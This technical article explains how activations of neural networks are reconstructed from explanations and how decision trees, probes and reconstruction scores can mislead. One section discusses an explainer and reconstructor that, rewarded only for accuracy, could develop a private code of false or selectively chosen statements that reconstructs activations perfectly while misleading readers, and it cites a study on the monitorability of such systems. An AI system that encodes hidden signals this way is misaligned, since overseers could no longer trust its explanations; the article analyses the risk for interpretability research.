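# Trade-offs between simplicity, faithfulness and reconstruction quality in explanations of neural activations

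## How an activation is reconstructed from an explanation

Reconstructing an activation from an explanation tests how well the explanation describes part of a neural network. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a board position, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms what these numbers represent. Given a good explanation, a person or program should be able to predict roughly what the numbers were, so the test measures how far the predictions are from the actual values.

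### Activations, neurons and features

An activation is the number, or vector (ordered list) of numbers, that a part of a neural network produces for a given input. Anthropic's general-audience announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words a language model receives and the words it produces. The smallest part that researchers usually study is a neuron, which combines its inputs into a single number. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so each neuron has one activation per token. Many of these neurons are in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs).

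Early researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains networks by their internal representations and computations, looked for single neurons with a recognisable meaning. They found some. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes units in image networks whose activations lined up with visual concepts that people could name. Many other neurons can't be interpreted this way, because a network can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for many concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises as the claim that a language model's activations contain more features than dimensions, so the features have to overlap.

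"Feature" has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary of such directions, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). A broad definition is enough for reconstruction, so here a feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that researchers study as one item. On a given input, a feature's activation is one number, like a neuron's. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for both neurons and features, and most methods for explaining neurons apply to features unchanged.

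Researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder. This separate network encodes an activation vector as a list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list as a combination of a few learned directions. A transcoder is similar, but it takes the inputs of an MLP and reconstructs the MLP's outputs (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

Both tools reconstruct activations from numerical codes that a reader cannot interpret. Šekrst and Geld point out that a sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately from a few directions, and that its loss would be just as low if nobody could interpret any of them. A person or a model has to label each direction afterwards, typically by identifying what the inputs that activate it most have in common. Sparse autoencoders often learn tens of thousands of directions, too many to label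 by hand according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Researchers therefore began to automate the labelling, and then needed an automatic way to check the labels.

### The explainer and the reconstructor

An explainer, which may be a person, a program or a language model, produces an explanation of an activation. A reconstructor then turns the explanation into a predicted activation. The difference between this prediction and the activation the network produced is the reconstruction error.

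Oikarinen and colleagues argue that the goal of an explanation is to give a human-interpretable approximation of the function from the input to the unit's activation. An explanation therefore has to cover the inputs that leave the unit inactive as well as those that activate it. Their toy example is a neuron that is active only on pets, and the test set contains pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A reconstructor using the explanation "pet" predicts all six activations correctly. The explanation "dog" makes it miss the cat, and "animal" makes it wrongly predict that the neuron is active on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. An investigator who looked only at the three pictures with high activations would not notice the problem with "animal", since all three show animals.

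For language models, the dominant form of the scheme goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure. GPT-4 received five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron was highly active, together with the neuron's activations, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. It then wrote a description of what the neuron detects. In a separate step, GPT-4 received the description and new text, without the true activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true values.

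A reconstructor of this kind is called a simulator. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses Google's Gemini Flash as its simulator and prints the instruction it gives the model. The model receives a description of what a feature detects and several pieces of text, and must return only a list of numbers from 0 (the feature would not activate at all) to 10 (it would activate very strongly).

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its early explanations scored poorly and that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

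### Explanations of a unit and explanations of a single activation

In the pet example and in OpenAI's procedure, the explainer writes a single explanation *E* that describes a neuron over all inputs. For each input *x*, the reconstructor *R* uses both *E* and *x* to predict the activation, *R*(*E*, *x*). *NeuronScope* (2026) formalizes the scheme this way and computes the score on held-out inputs, meaning inputs not used to produce the explanation.

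An explanation can be a decision tree, a branching set of tests, instead of a sentence. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For each of its MLP neurons, they fitted a tree of tests on the state of the board. A neuron's tree stays the same from game to game, and following its branches for any position gives a predicted activation.

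An explainer can also write a new explanation for each activation vector. It receives the vector *h* and produces a text *E*(*h*) about that vector alone. The reconstructor has to rebuild the whole vector from this text, without access to the original input, so the prediction is *R*(*E*(*h*)). Natural language autoencoders work this way, with one language model describing the activation and another rebuilding it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took the activation at the line break, before the model had written anything. The text for that activation described a humorous verse, probably about a rabbit, which suggested that the model already represented the coming rhyme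 word. The next token has a different activation, so it gets a different text.

A reconstruction score means something different for an explanation of a unit than for an explanation of a single activation. An explanation of a unit is a general claim, and it scores lower when it gives wrong predictions for inputs that weren't used to write it. An explanation of a single activation makes no claim about other inputs, and it is written with access to the activation to be reconstructed. Šekrst and Geld conclude that successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but leaves open whether the text describes it accurately. Some early evidence supports this view. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test by Chalnev, who independently developed the same kind of system. His system's texts identified the right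 activation among 1,000 candidates in 95.7% of cases. He took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle of describing and reconstructing activations worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

### Decision trees, rule lists and predicates

When a language model reconstructs an activation, some of its accuracy may come from the model's own extensive knowledge instead of the explanation. Researchers can avoid this by writing the explanation in a form that a very simple mechanism can apply. They fit a human-readable surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates a network or one part of it.

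Decision trees and rule lists are two such kinds. Both use predicates, which are named yes-or-no statements about the input, such as "square D1 is empty". A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies gives the output. A decision tree tests one predicate at a time, and each answer determines the next test, until the input reaches an end point, called a leaf, which stores the output.

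Singh and colleagues mention a neuron in the Othello network that earlier researchers had linked to three conditions: a player has just moved to A4, B4 is occupied, and C4 is occupied. With activation values made up for illustration, a rule list for a neuron of this sort could be:

```
IF A4 was just played AND B4 is occupied AND C4 is occupied THEN 1.2
ELSE IF A4 was just played THEN 0.3
ELSE 0.0
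```

Suppose A4 was just played, B4 is occupied and C4 is empty. The condition on the top line fails and the condition on the next line holds, so the predicted activation is 0.3. If the neuron's true activation is 0.5, the prediction is off by 0.2.

A decision tree can express the same content. It first tests whether A4 was just played and outputs 0.0 if not. If so, it tests whether B4 is occupied and, if that is also true, whether C4 is occupied. Two of the tree's four leaves hold the value 0.3, because a tree needs a separate leaf for each path to the same answer. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf amounts to a rule whose conditions are joined by AND. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes rule lists in which each rule ends in a label, since people mostly use these models for classification. To predict an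 activation, a number replaces the label.

Here, the explainer is the program that fits the tree or list, together with the people who chose the predicates. The tree or list is the explanation. The reconstructor only checks which predicates are true and looks up a number, so it cannot use outside knowledge to make up for a poor explanation.

### Three aims that can conflict

Simplicity is how little a person has to take in to understand and use the explanation. For a decision tree, Vidal and Ferry relate it to the tree's depth and number of leaves. Reconstruction quality is how close the predicted activations are to the true ones. Faithfulness is how well the content of the explanation agrees with what the network computes.

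Better reconstruction often requires a more complex explanation. OpenAI conceded that some neurons may behave in ways that no short description can capture, for instance because they represent many unrelated concepts at once. The form of the explanation can also add complexity. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) considers a decision tree that has to separate the points on either side of the diagonal line *y* = *x*. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one coordinate with a fixed number, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and greater accuracy requires more steps. The resulting mass of if-then rules is no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network. If the tree could use the predicate "*y* is greater than *x*", one test would be enough. The complexity of an accurate surrogate therefore depends heavily on the predicates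 it can use.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee faithfulness either, and reducing the error can make an explanation less faithful. Suppose a neuron depends on only one of two squares that fill up together in nearly all recorded games. A tree that tests the wrong square will predict almost as well as one that tests the right square. An extra branch that exploits such a coincidence will even reduce the error on those games, but it adds a condition that the network does not use. OpenAI similarly warned that an explanation can get a high score under its method by describing a correlation, and then do very poorly on texts unlike those used to produce the explanation.

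Simplicity and faithfulness conflict when a short explanation leaves out conditions that the network uses. The shorter explanation may also be more convincing. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) warn that an explanation can seem plausible and still be incomplete or unrelated to the model's internals. They cite a case in which two groups of researchers analysed the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid explanations of the same model, but proposed incompatible mechanisms.

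A small tree can be simple, accurate and faithful at once if the neuron follows a short rule and the right predicates are available, so none of these conflicts is inevitable. But nobody knows beforehand which neurons meet these conditions.

This difficulty affects both the people who produce explanations and the people who judge them. Producing an explanation involves choosing the predicates, fitting the tree or rule list, and deciding when another branch is no longer worth the extra effort of reading it. People judging someone else's explanation, which often comes with a single impressive score, need to find out what the score measured, on which inputs, and how much of the prediction the reconstructor could have made without the explanation.

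## Deciding what the explainer supplies and what the reconstructor may add

A predicted activation can draw on up to four sources. The first is the explanation, and the second is whatever the reconstructor learned from earlier activations, such as the numbers stored in a tree's leaves. If the reconstructor is a language model, it also has knowledge from before it was trained to reconstruct activations. Finally, some reconstructors see part of the input. OpenAI's simulator, for example, can make reasonable guesses from the text even if the description of the neuron is poor.

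A high score supports the explanation only if the other sources could not have produced that score on their own. A simple check is to run the reconstructor again without an explanation, or with the explanation of a different neuron. If the correlation with the true activations is 0.60 with the right explanation and 0.55 with a wrong one, most of the score does not depend on having the right explanation.

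### What four kinds of reconstructor can add

A lookup table stores one activation for each label. It contains no prior knowledge and doesn't receive the input, but its stored activations supply the entire prediction, since the label only selects an entry.

A decision tree over named predicates also outputs values stored at its leaves. When a tree explains a neuron, a reader can inspect these values along with the tree's questions, so they are part of the explanation. But if the explainer writes a new explanation for each activation by answering those questions, the answers are the explanation and the leaf values belong to the reconstructor.

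A linear dictionary, such as the decoder of a sparse autoencoder, adds up learned directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. These activations are real numbers, which can carry far more detail than yes-or-no answers. The calculation does not use the features' names.

Even random features can be enough for a linear reconstructor. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied systems that convert an image network's activations into scores for named concepts, such as "striped", and classify the image from those scores. Replacing the concepts with *K* random directions gives each activation *K* meaningless scores. They proved that if the activations lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace of a much larger space and *K* is at least *m*, a matrix calculation almost surely recovers each activation exactly from its scores.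 For activations that lie on a plane, two random scores are enough. In their experiments on real images, the reconstruction error fell steadily as they added random directions.

A reconstructor can add the most to an explanation when it is a language model. In a natural language autoencoder, as Šekrst and Geld describe it, the reconstructor is a copy of the model under study, cut off after the layer that produced the activation and followed by a learned linear map and offset. If the explanation only quoted the input, this copy could recompute much of the activation by running the same layers on the quotation, even though the explanation would contain no interpretation of it.

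A similar confusion arises when one model both reads an activation and answers questions about it, because its answer may depend more on the question than on the activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates the two steps. One model turns the activation into text without seeing any question, and another answers the question from that text alone.

### Perfect reconstruction from meaningless explanations

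Suppose an explainer has to describe eight activation vectors of two numbers each. It gives each vector an arbitrary word, and a lookup table stores the vector for each word. The last three columns of the table below show a different code, which uses answers to three questions about the input text.

| Activation | Word | Is the text in French? | Is it about sport? | Does it contain a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
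| (2, 1) | teapot | no | no | no |
| (−2, −1) | gravel | no | no | yes |
| (1, −2) | violin | no | yes | no |
| (−1, 2) | Tuesday | no | yes | yes |
| (3, 0) | lemon | yes | no | no |
| (−3, 0) | ladder | yes | no | yes |
| (0, 3) | pigeon | yes | yes | no |
| (0, −3) | candle | yes | yes | yes |

Given the word "violin", the lookup table returns (1, −2). It rebuilds all eight vectors with zero error, although the words mean nothing.

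Testing on new activations may not expose the trick. For a new vector (2.1, 0.9), the explainer can output "teapot", the word for the nearest stored vector, and the table returns (2, 1), which is very close.

Replacing the lookup table with a decision tree doesn't solve the problem. Three yes-or-no answers can select any of eight leaves. Suppose all eight vectors come from English sentences about cooking that contain no numbers, and the true answer to every question is "no". If the explainer answers truthfully, all eight inputs reach the same leaf. The best value to store there is the average of the vectors, (0, 0), and its mean squared distance from them is 7. If the explainer instead gives the answers in the table, each input reaches its own leaf and the error is zero. Half of those 24 answers are false, and the false ones account for the entire improvement.

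An explainer and a tree could arrive at this code if they were trained together and rewarded only for accurate reconstruction, because the wording of the questions does not affect the reward. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares such a pair to the players in the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a signal means whatever the sender and receiver have settled on. The paper tested one trained system and found no private code, but the training objective does not rule one out.

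Someone therefore has to check the truth of each predicate independently of the reconstruction. It is safest to have a program or a separate model answer the questions from the input alone, with no access to the activation and no reward for a good reconstruction. The answers should also cover a fixed list of questions, because an explainer that can choose which of eight true statements to make can use that choice to select one of eight leaves, just as it could with false answers.

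Explanations have to be tested for both truth and reconstruction. Truth alone is not enough because, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out, "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. An explainer rewarded only for truth could always give that explanation.

### Choosing the predicates

For a board game, a program can compute predicates such as "D1 is empty" exactly from the moves. The explainer cannot influence the answers, and anyone can verify them, so ground-truth facts are the best predicates where they are available.

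Such predicates can still hide a lot of complexity. Suppose a neuron in the Othello network is active exactly when the player may move to the corner A1. With the predicate "A1 is a legal move", the neuron's tree needs only one test. But a move is legal only if the square is empty and the new disc would trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. From A1, such a line can run in three directions and trap one to six discs, which gives 18 arrangements to check. A tree that could test only single squares would need many branches to check them all.

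The short tree is accurate, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know when the neuron is active. But the network's task is to predict legal moves, so the tree only names the result the network has to compute, without explaining how the network computes it. A fair comparison between two trees has to count the definitions of their predicates as well as their tests.

#### Outputs of linear probes

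A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations. A probe's output can serve as a predicate, such as "the network represents this square as empty". This predicate describes the network's internal state, which may be more relevant to a neuron than the true state of the board.

The drawback is that the predicate already contains information from the activations. If a probe reads the same vector that the tree has to rebuild, each answer reveals which side of a boundary the vector is on, whatever the probe is called. Probing an earlier layer reduces this problem because the tree then has to relate one part of the network to another.

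A probe can also fail on inputs unlike those used to train it. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept detectors on abstract patterns and then applied them to images of single objects. The detectors were 98% accurate on the patterns and 77% accurate on the objects. A classifier trained on the detectors' outputs still identified every object, because it could adapt to their mistakes. When the researchers replaced this classifier with the correct rule for combining concepts into classes, classification accuracy dropped to 21%.

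#### Questions answered by a language model

A language model can decide whether a sentence describes a physical action, which no simple program can do. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) represented text by a model's answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, then used the answers to predict brain activity, measured by fMRI, in three people listening to stories. GPT-4 proposed 674 questions, a statistical procedure selected 29, and a linear formula combined the answers. For one listener, the predictions had a correlation of 0.122 with the measurements, compared with 0.118 for an established method that used 985 features. The same scheme could also predict the activation of a neuron in a language model. The answering model sees only the text, so it can't adjust its answers to encode the measurement.

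Benara and colleagues also checked the models' answers against the known labels of 54 datasets. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance for "Is the input about math research?" The texts that should have received a "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models said "yes" to most of them. A tree that used this question would actually be testing for something like "quantitative research" without its reader knowing.

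The prediction score might not reveal such errors. To reduce computation, the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate the original answers. The smaller model disagreed with those answers 11.5% of the time, but the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. The researchers explain that each prediction combines many questions and many short stretches of text, so individual mistakes have less effect.

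Doubtful answers can be easy to overlook. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) illustrates a similar method with the sentence "Apple is a technology company." A language model answers "yes" to "Is the article about AI?" and "no" to questions about sports and food. The "yes" is hardly accurate, but it helps distinguish the sentence from texts about sports or food.

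Questions can also be too specific to be useful. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) arranges questions in a hierarchy from general to specific. With a limited number of questions, general ones tended to perform better than the same number of specific ones. A small tree may therefore do better with broad predicates, even if a much larger one would benefit from specific ones.

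#### Labelled features

Labeled features from a sparse autoencoder can serve as predicates, but a label may describe only part of what activates its feature. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained a network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and extracted features from it. For each feature, a program searched for a rule that picked out only people who activated it strongly. The rules often missed many of those people.

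The rule for one feature was that the person is female, aged 18 or under and works no more than 24 hours a week. It covered 24% (236 of 978) of the people in the training data who strongly activated the feature. The best rules in the paper's selection covered 82%.

Elhadri and colleagues' network makes predictions from a weighted sum of the labelled features, which is why they call it fully interpretable. But the sum uses the features' actual activations, including those that the rules miss. Anyone who uses labelled features as predicates has to decide whether a test refers to the feature, which will usually give the better reconstruction, or to its label, which is all the reader understands.

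### When errors in concept labels matter

Probes need labelled examples, and the labels often come from another model that makes mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when such mistakes lead to a wrong probe. Let *f*ⱼ(*x*) be the network's *j*-th activation on input *x*, and let *δ*(*x*) be the supplied label minus the true label. They proved that a linear probe trained on the faulty labels is also the best linear probe for the true labels exactly when

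E[*δ*(*x*) *f*ⱼ(*x*)] = 0 for every *j*,

where E stands for the average over inputs.

The proof compares the slopes of two loss functions, one for the faulty labels and one for the true labels. When the probe minimizes the loss on the faulty labels, the slope of that loss is zero in every direction. Switching to the true labels changes the slope by an amount proportional to E[*δ*(*x*) *f*ⱼ(*x*)]. If this is zero for every *j*, the slope of the loss on the true labels is also zero. Both losses are convex (bowl-shaped), so the probe minimizes the loss on the true labels too.

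The condition holds if all the labels are right, or if the errors are unrelated to the activations and so cancel out on average. Systematic errors break it. For example, a labelling model might report a boat whenever it detects water. The network's activations also respond to water, so the probe learns to make the same mistake.

To test this, the researchers used synthetic images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. Probes trained on true labels with 25% random noise identified the concepts with 98% accuracy. With labels from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, accuracy was only 56%. Classifiers trained on the probes' outputs were at least 99% accurate in both cases, so their accuracy did not reveal the difference. However, the directions learned from the noisy labels were almost perpendicular to those learned from the true labels, with an average cosine similarity of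 0.02, so a probe can predict a concept well without finding the same direction.

Average accuracy can also be misleading. Probes trained on labels from the object detector Grounding DINO were 85% accurate on individual concepts, but applying the correct rule to their outputs identified only 4% of the objects, barely more than chance. The detector often missed concepts that were present. If a predicate is rarely true, a model that always outputs "no" is right most of the time, so accuracy should be measured separately on inputs where the predicate is true.

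The theorem concerns the labels that a linear probe learns from, but random errors still do harm when a tree uses the answers to predict an activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when a predicate is true and 0 when it is false, and each case occurs half the time. With correct answers, a tree with one test makes no error. If 10% of the answers are wrong at random, the average activations at the two leaves become 0.9 and 0.1, and the mean squared error rises to 0.09. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.25, so the wrong answers remove over a third of the tree's advantage over that baseline.

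### What a powerful probe learns by itself

Researchers who used probes to study language models had already faced the problem of deciding which part of a system was responsible for a result. For example, they would train a probe to predict each word's part of speech from a model's activations. High accuracy could mean either that the model had learned about parts of speech or that a powerful probe had learned the task by itself.

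Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual set of 45, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The results below are for the language model ELMo, and the last two probes are small neural networks with one hidden layer.

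| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but far better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise.

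*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a language model used as a probe reached 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questioned the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe, since the activations may contain information that helps with the random task.

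More recent work adapts the control to the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's internal states would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The paper's control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left only the link between position and success. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

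*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed that choosing probes only for simplicity also fails, because it favours a representation that merely gives each word its own code. Such a code contains no grammar, but a simple probe can easily attach a tag to each word. A lookup table built from the training data got 86% of English parts of speech right. If accuracy is the only criterion, the choice shifts to ever more powerful probes, which reveal more about the sentence than about how the model represents it.

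Pimentel and colleagues recommended plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity and using harder tasks. When they trained probes to predict the grammatical links between all the words in a sentence, representations from the language model BERT clearly outperformed those that ignored context. On part-of-speech tagging, the difference had been small or reversed.

One of their measures of complexity also works for decision trees. They shuffled the labels, retrained the probe and recorded how well it fitted the shuffled training data. A researcher can likewise shuffle the activations among the inputs and refit the tree. The predicates then have no real connection to the activations, so whatever the tree gets right on the training data is memorisation. A tree with a few leaves will usually fit the shuffled data poorly, while one with thousands may fit it well, even though each of its tests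 is easy to read.

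## Fitting a decision tree or rule list and scoring its error

To fit a decision tree to a neuron, a researcher first runs the network on many inputs and records the neuron's activation on each one. A program then checks which predicates are true of each input. This gives a table with one row per input, one column per predicate and a last column for the activation. Singh and colleagues used 320 predicates for each Othello position, five for each of the 64 squares. Three record whether the square is empty, holds one of the player's own discs or holds an opponent's disc. The other two record whether the last move was on that square and whether it flipped a disc there.

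The next step is to divide the data into a training set, a validation set for pruning and a test set for the final score. All positions from one game have to go into the same set, and so do all tokens from one document. Consecutive positions in a game share most of their discs, so with a random split nearly every test position would have a near copy in the training data, and a tree that had memorised those games would look accurate. Singh and colleagues trained on 6,000 games and tested on 500. They also tried up to 30,000 training games with a simpler type of tree and found only marginal gains beyond 6,000.

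The tree starts as a single leaf that holds the mean activation. The fitting program tries every predicate as the first test and keeps the one that most reduces the squared error, then does the same on each side of the split. Suppose *n* inputs reach some point in the tree. A test sends *n*₁ of them one way and *n*₂ the other, and the average activations on the two sides are *m*₁ and *m*₂. The test reduces the mean squared error on those *n* inputs by

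(*n*₁/*n*) × (*n*₂/*n*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₂)².

A good test separates high activations from low ones without leaving either side nearly empty. Each leaf stores the mean of the training activations that reach it, because any other value *c* would add (*c* − mean)² to that leaf's mean squared error.

This procedure is greedy because it never revises an earlier test. Vidal and Ferry call such choices myopic and review methods that optimise the whole tree at once, but greedy fitting has long been the standard.

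A tree that keeps growing will eventually overfit its training data. Pruning removes splits that do not reduce the error on the validation set, or that reduce it by less than a chosen amount per added leaf. Singh and colleagues instead limited growth in advance. Their trees have at most four splits on any path and at least 50 positions in every leaf, and they do not split groups of fewer than 100 positions. The final tree then predicts the activations in the test set, which should not have been used in any earlier choice.

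### A neuron worked out in full

Let A, B and C be independent predicates, each true half the time. A neuron's activation is 1.0 if A and B are true, 0.4 if A and C are true but B is false, and 0 otherwise. A quarter of inputs give 1.0 and an eighth give 0.4, so the mean is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3. The mean of the squared activations is 0.27, so the variance is 0.27 − 0.3² = 0.18, which is also the mean squared error of always predicting 0.3.

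The average activation is 0.6 when A is true and 0 when it is false, so testing A first would reduce the error by ¼ × 0.6² = 0.09. Testing B first would reduce it by 0.04 and testing C first by 0.0025, so the tree starts with A.

If A is false, the activation is always 0, so no further test is needed. If A is true, testing B splits the inputs into a group that averages 1.0 and a group that averages 0.2. This reduces the error on this half of the inputs by 0.16, or 0.08 overall. The only remaining error is on inputs where A is true and B is false. Their activations are 0.4 or 0 depending on C, and a tree that doesn't test C predicts the average, 0.2, for all of them.

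| Tests in the tree | Values at the leaves | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 |
| A | 0, 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| A, then B | 0, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| A, then B, then C | 0, 0, 0.4, 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

Testing C last reduces the error by 0.01, four times as much as testing it first would have. How much a test reduces the error depends on the tests above it, and the greedy procedure doesn't look ahead.

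### Turning leaves into an OR of ANDs

Readers often mainly want to know when a neuron is highly active. Each path through the tree is an AND of conditions, so joining the paths to all the high-value leaves with OR gives a single logical formula in disjunctive normal form.

Singh and colleagues used Otsu's threshold to decide which leaves count as high. It divides values into two groups so that the variance within the groups is as small as possible. For the toy neuron, this puts 1.0 in the high group and both 0.4 and 0 in the low group, so the formula becomes "A AND B" and leaves out C.

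They also fitted trees that only predict whether a neuron is on, counting it as on if its activation was more than a tenth of its maximum in the training data. By that rule, an activation of 0.4 is on, so the formula becomes "(A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B AND C)", which simplifies to "A AND (B OR C)". The two formulas describe the same neuron with different cut-offs, so a formula should always come with its cut-off. Both formulas also discard information. Predicting one average when the formula is true and another when it is false gives an R² of 0.91 for "A AND B" and 0.83 for the longer formula, whereas the full tree has an R² of 1.

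The raw formulas can be awkward to read. For example, a path might require that E2 is not empty and doesn't hold an opponent's disc. Singh and colleagues' program rewrites this as "E2 is mine".

### Rule learners and linear formulas

A tree's paths never overlap, which is why the longer formula above first had to include "NOT B". Rule learners can avoid this. RIPPER, a classic rule learner, predicts only whether a neuron is on or off. It builds one rule at a time, adding conditions until the rule covers few or no "off" inputs, and then prunes the rule on separate data. It then sets aside the inputs the rule covers and searches the rest for another rule. For the toy neuron with the lower cut-off, it could learn "A AND B" and then "A AND C".

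A rule list that predicts activations instead stores a mean for each rule, calculated over the inputs that reach it and satisfy it:

```
IF A AND B THEN 1.0
ELSE IF A AND C THEN 0.4
ELSE 0.0
```

The list can leave out "NOT B" because its rules are applied in order. It is shorter than the tree, but a reader has to remember that the 0.4 on the second line applies only if the first line failed. This becomes hard when there are many rules.

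Sparse linear regression gives each predicate a weight and adds up the weights of those that are true. The best such formula for the toy neuron is

−0.25 + 0.6A + 0.4B + 0.1C,

where each letter equals 1 if the predicate is true and 0 if it is false. Its error is 0.0475 and its R² is 0.74, well below the 0.94 of a tree that tests only A and B. A sum can't express that B matters only when A is true. It predicts 0.15 when B alone is true and −0.25 when nothing is, although the activation is 0 in both cases.

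The lasso is the usual way to make the formula sparse. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. With a penalty of 0.05 per unit of weight, the toy neuron's weights shrink to 0.5, 0.3 and 0. This removes C from the formula, but it also makes the other weights too small, and R² falls to 0.69.

Singh and colleagues found that their trees scored higher than the lasso on R² and higher than RIPPER on F1 (defined below). Othello has many conditional rules, so this result may not carry over to neurons that add up evidence.

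### What the scores measure and how they mislead

In these definitions, *a* is the true activation and *p* is the predicted one. An input is "active" if *a* is above the chosen cut-off and "predicted active" if *p* is above it.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | average of (*a* − *p*)² |
| Fraction of variance explained (R² or FVE) | 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of *a*) |
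| Correlation | covariance of *a* and *p* ÷ product of their standard deviations |
| Cosine similarity | sum of *a* × *p* ÷ √(sum of *a*² × sum of *p*²) |
| Precision | share of inputs predicted active that are active |
| Recall | share of active inputs that are predicted active |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) |

For whole vectors, FVE divides the total squared error over all dimensions by their total variance. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some papers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, rather than the explanation as a predictor of the neuron, which swaps precision and recall.

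Mean squared error depends on the units and on how often the neuron is active. If A were true for only 1% of inputs instead of half, with the toy neuron otherwise unchanged, the error of the tree that tests only A would fall from 0.09 to 0.0018. Its R² would rise from 0.50 to 0.66, even though its predictions when A is true would be just as inaccurate as before. R² values from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

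FVE can be high even when the predictions capture none of the variation in most of a vector's dimensions. If one dimension has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 0.1 each, predicting the first perfectly and using the mean for each of the others gives an FVE of 0.91.

Correlation ignores scale. Predictions of 10, 4 and 0 for activations of 1.0, 0.4 and 0 have a correlation of 1, but their R² for the toy neuron is about −120. Scale doesn't matter if the reconstructor is a simulator that returns ratings from 0 to 10, but it does if the predictions have to replace the true activations in the network. A correlation also looks better than the equivalent R². Even after the best rescaling, predictions with a correlation of 0.8 explain only 0.8² = 64% of the variance.

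Oikarinen and colleagues warn that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. If the toy neuron's activations were all higher by 10, always predicting the mean would give a cosine similarity of 0.999.

Error scores can also be misleading for rarely active features. Suppose a feature activates at 1 on 100 of 10,000 tokens and at 0 on the rest. An explanation applies to 200 tokens, including 90 of the 100 active ones. The last row below uses the same explanation but predicts the mean activation for each group of tokens, those the explanation applies to and those it doesn't, as a tree's leaves would.

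| Prediction | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 99.0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | −0.01 |
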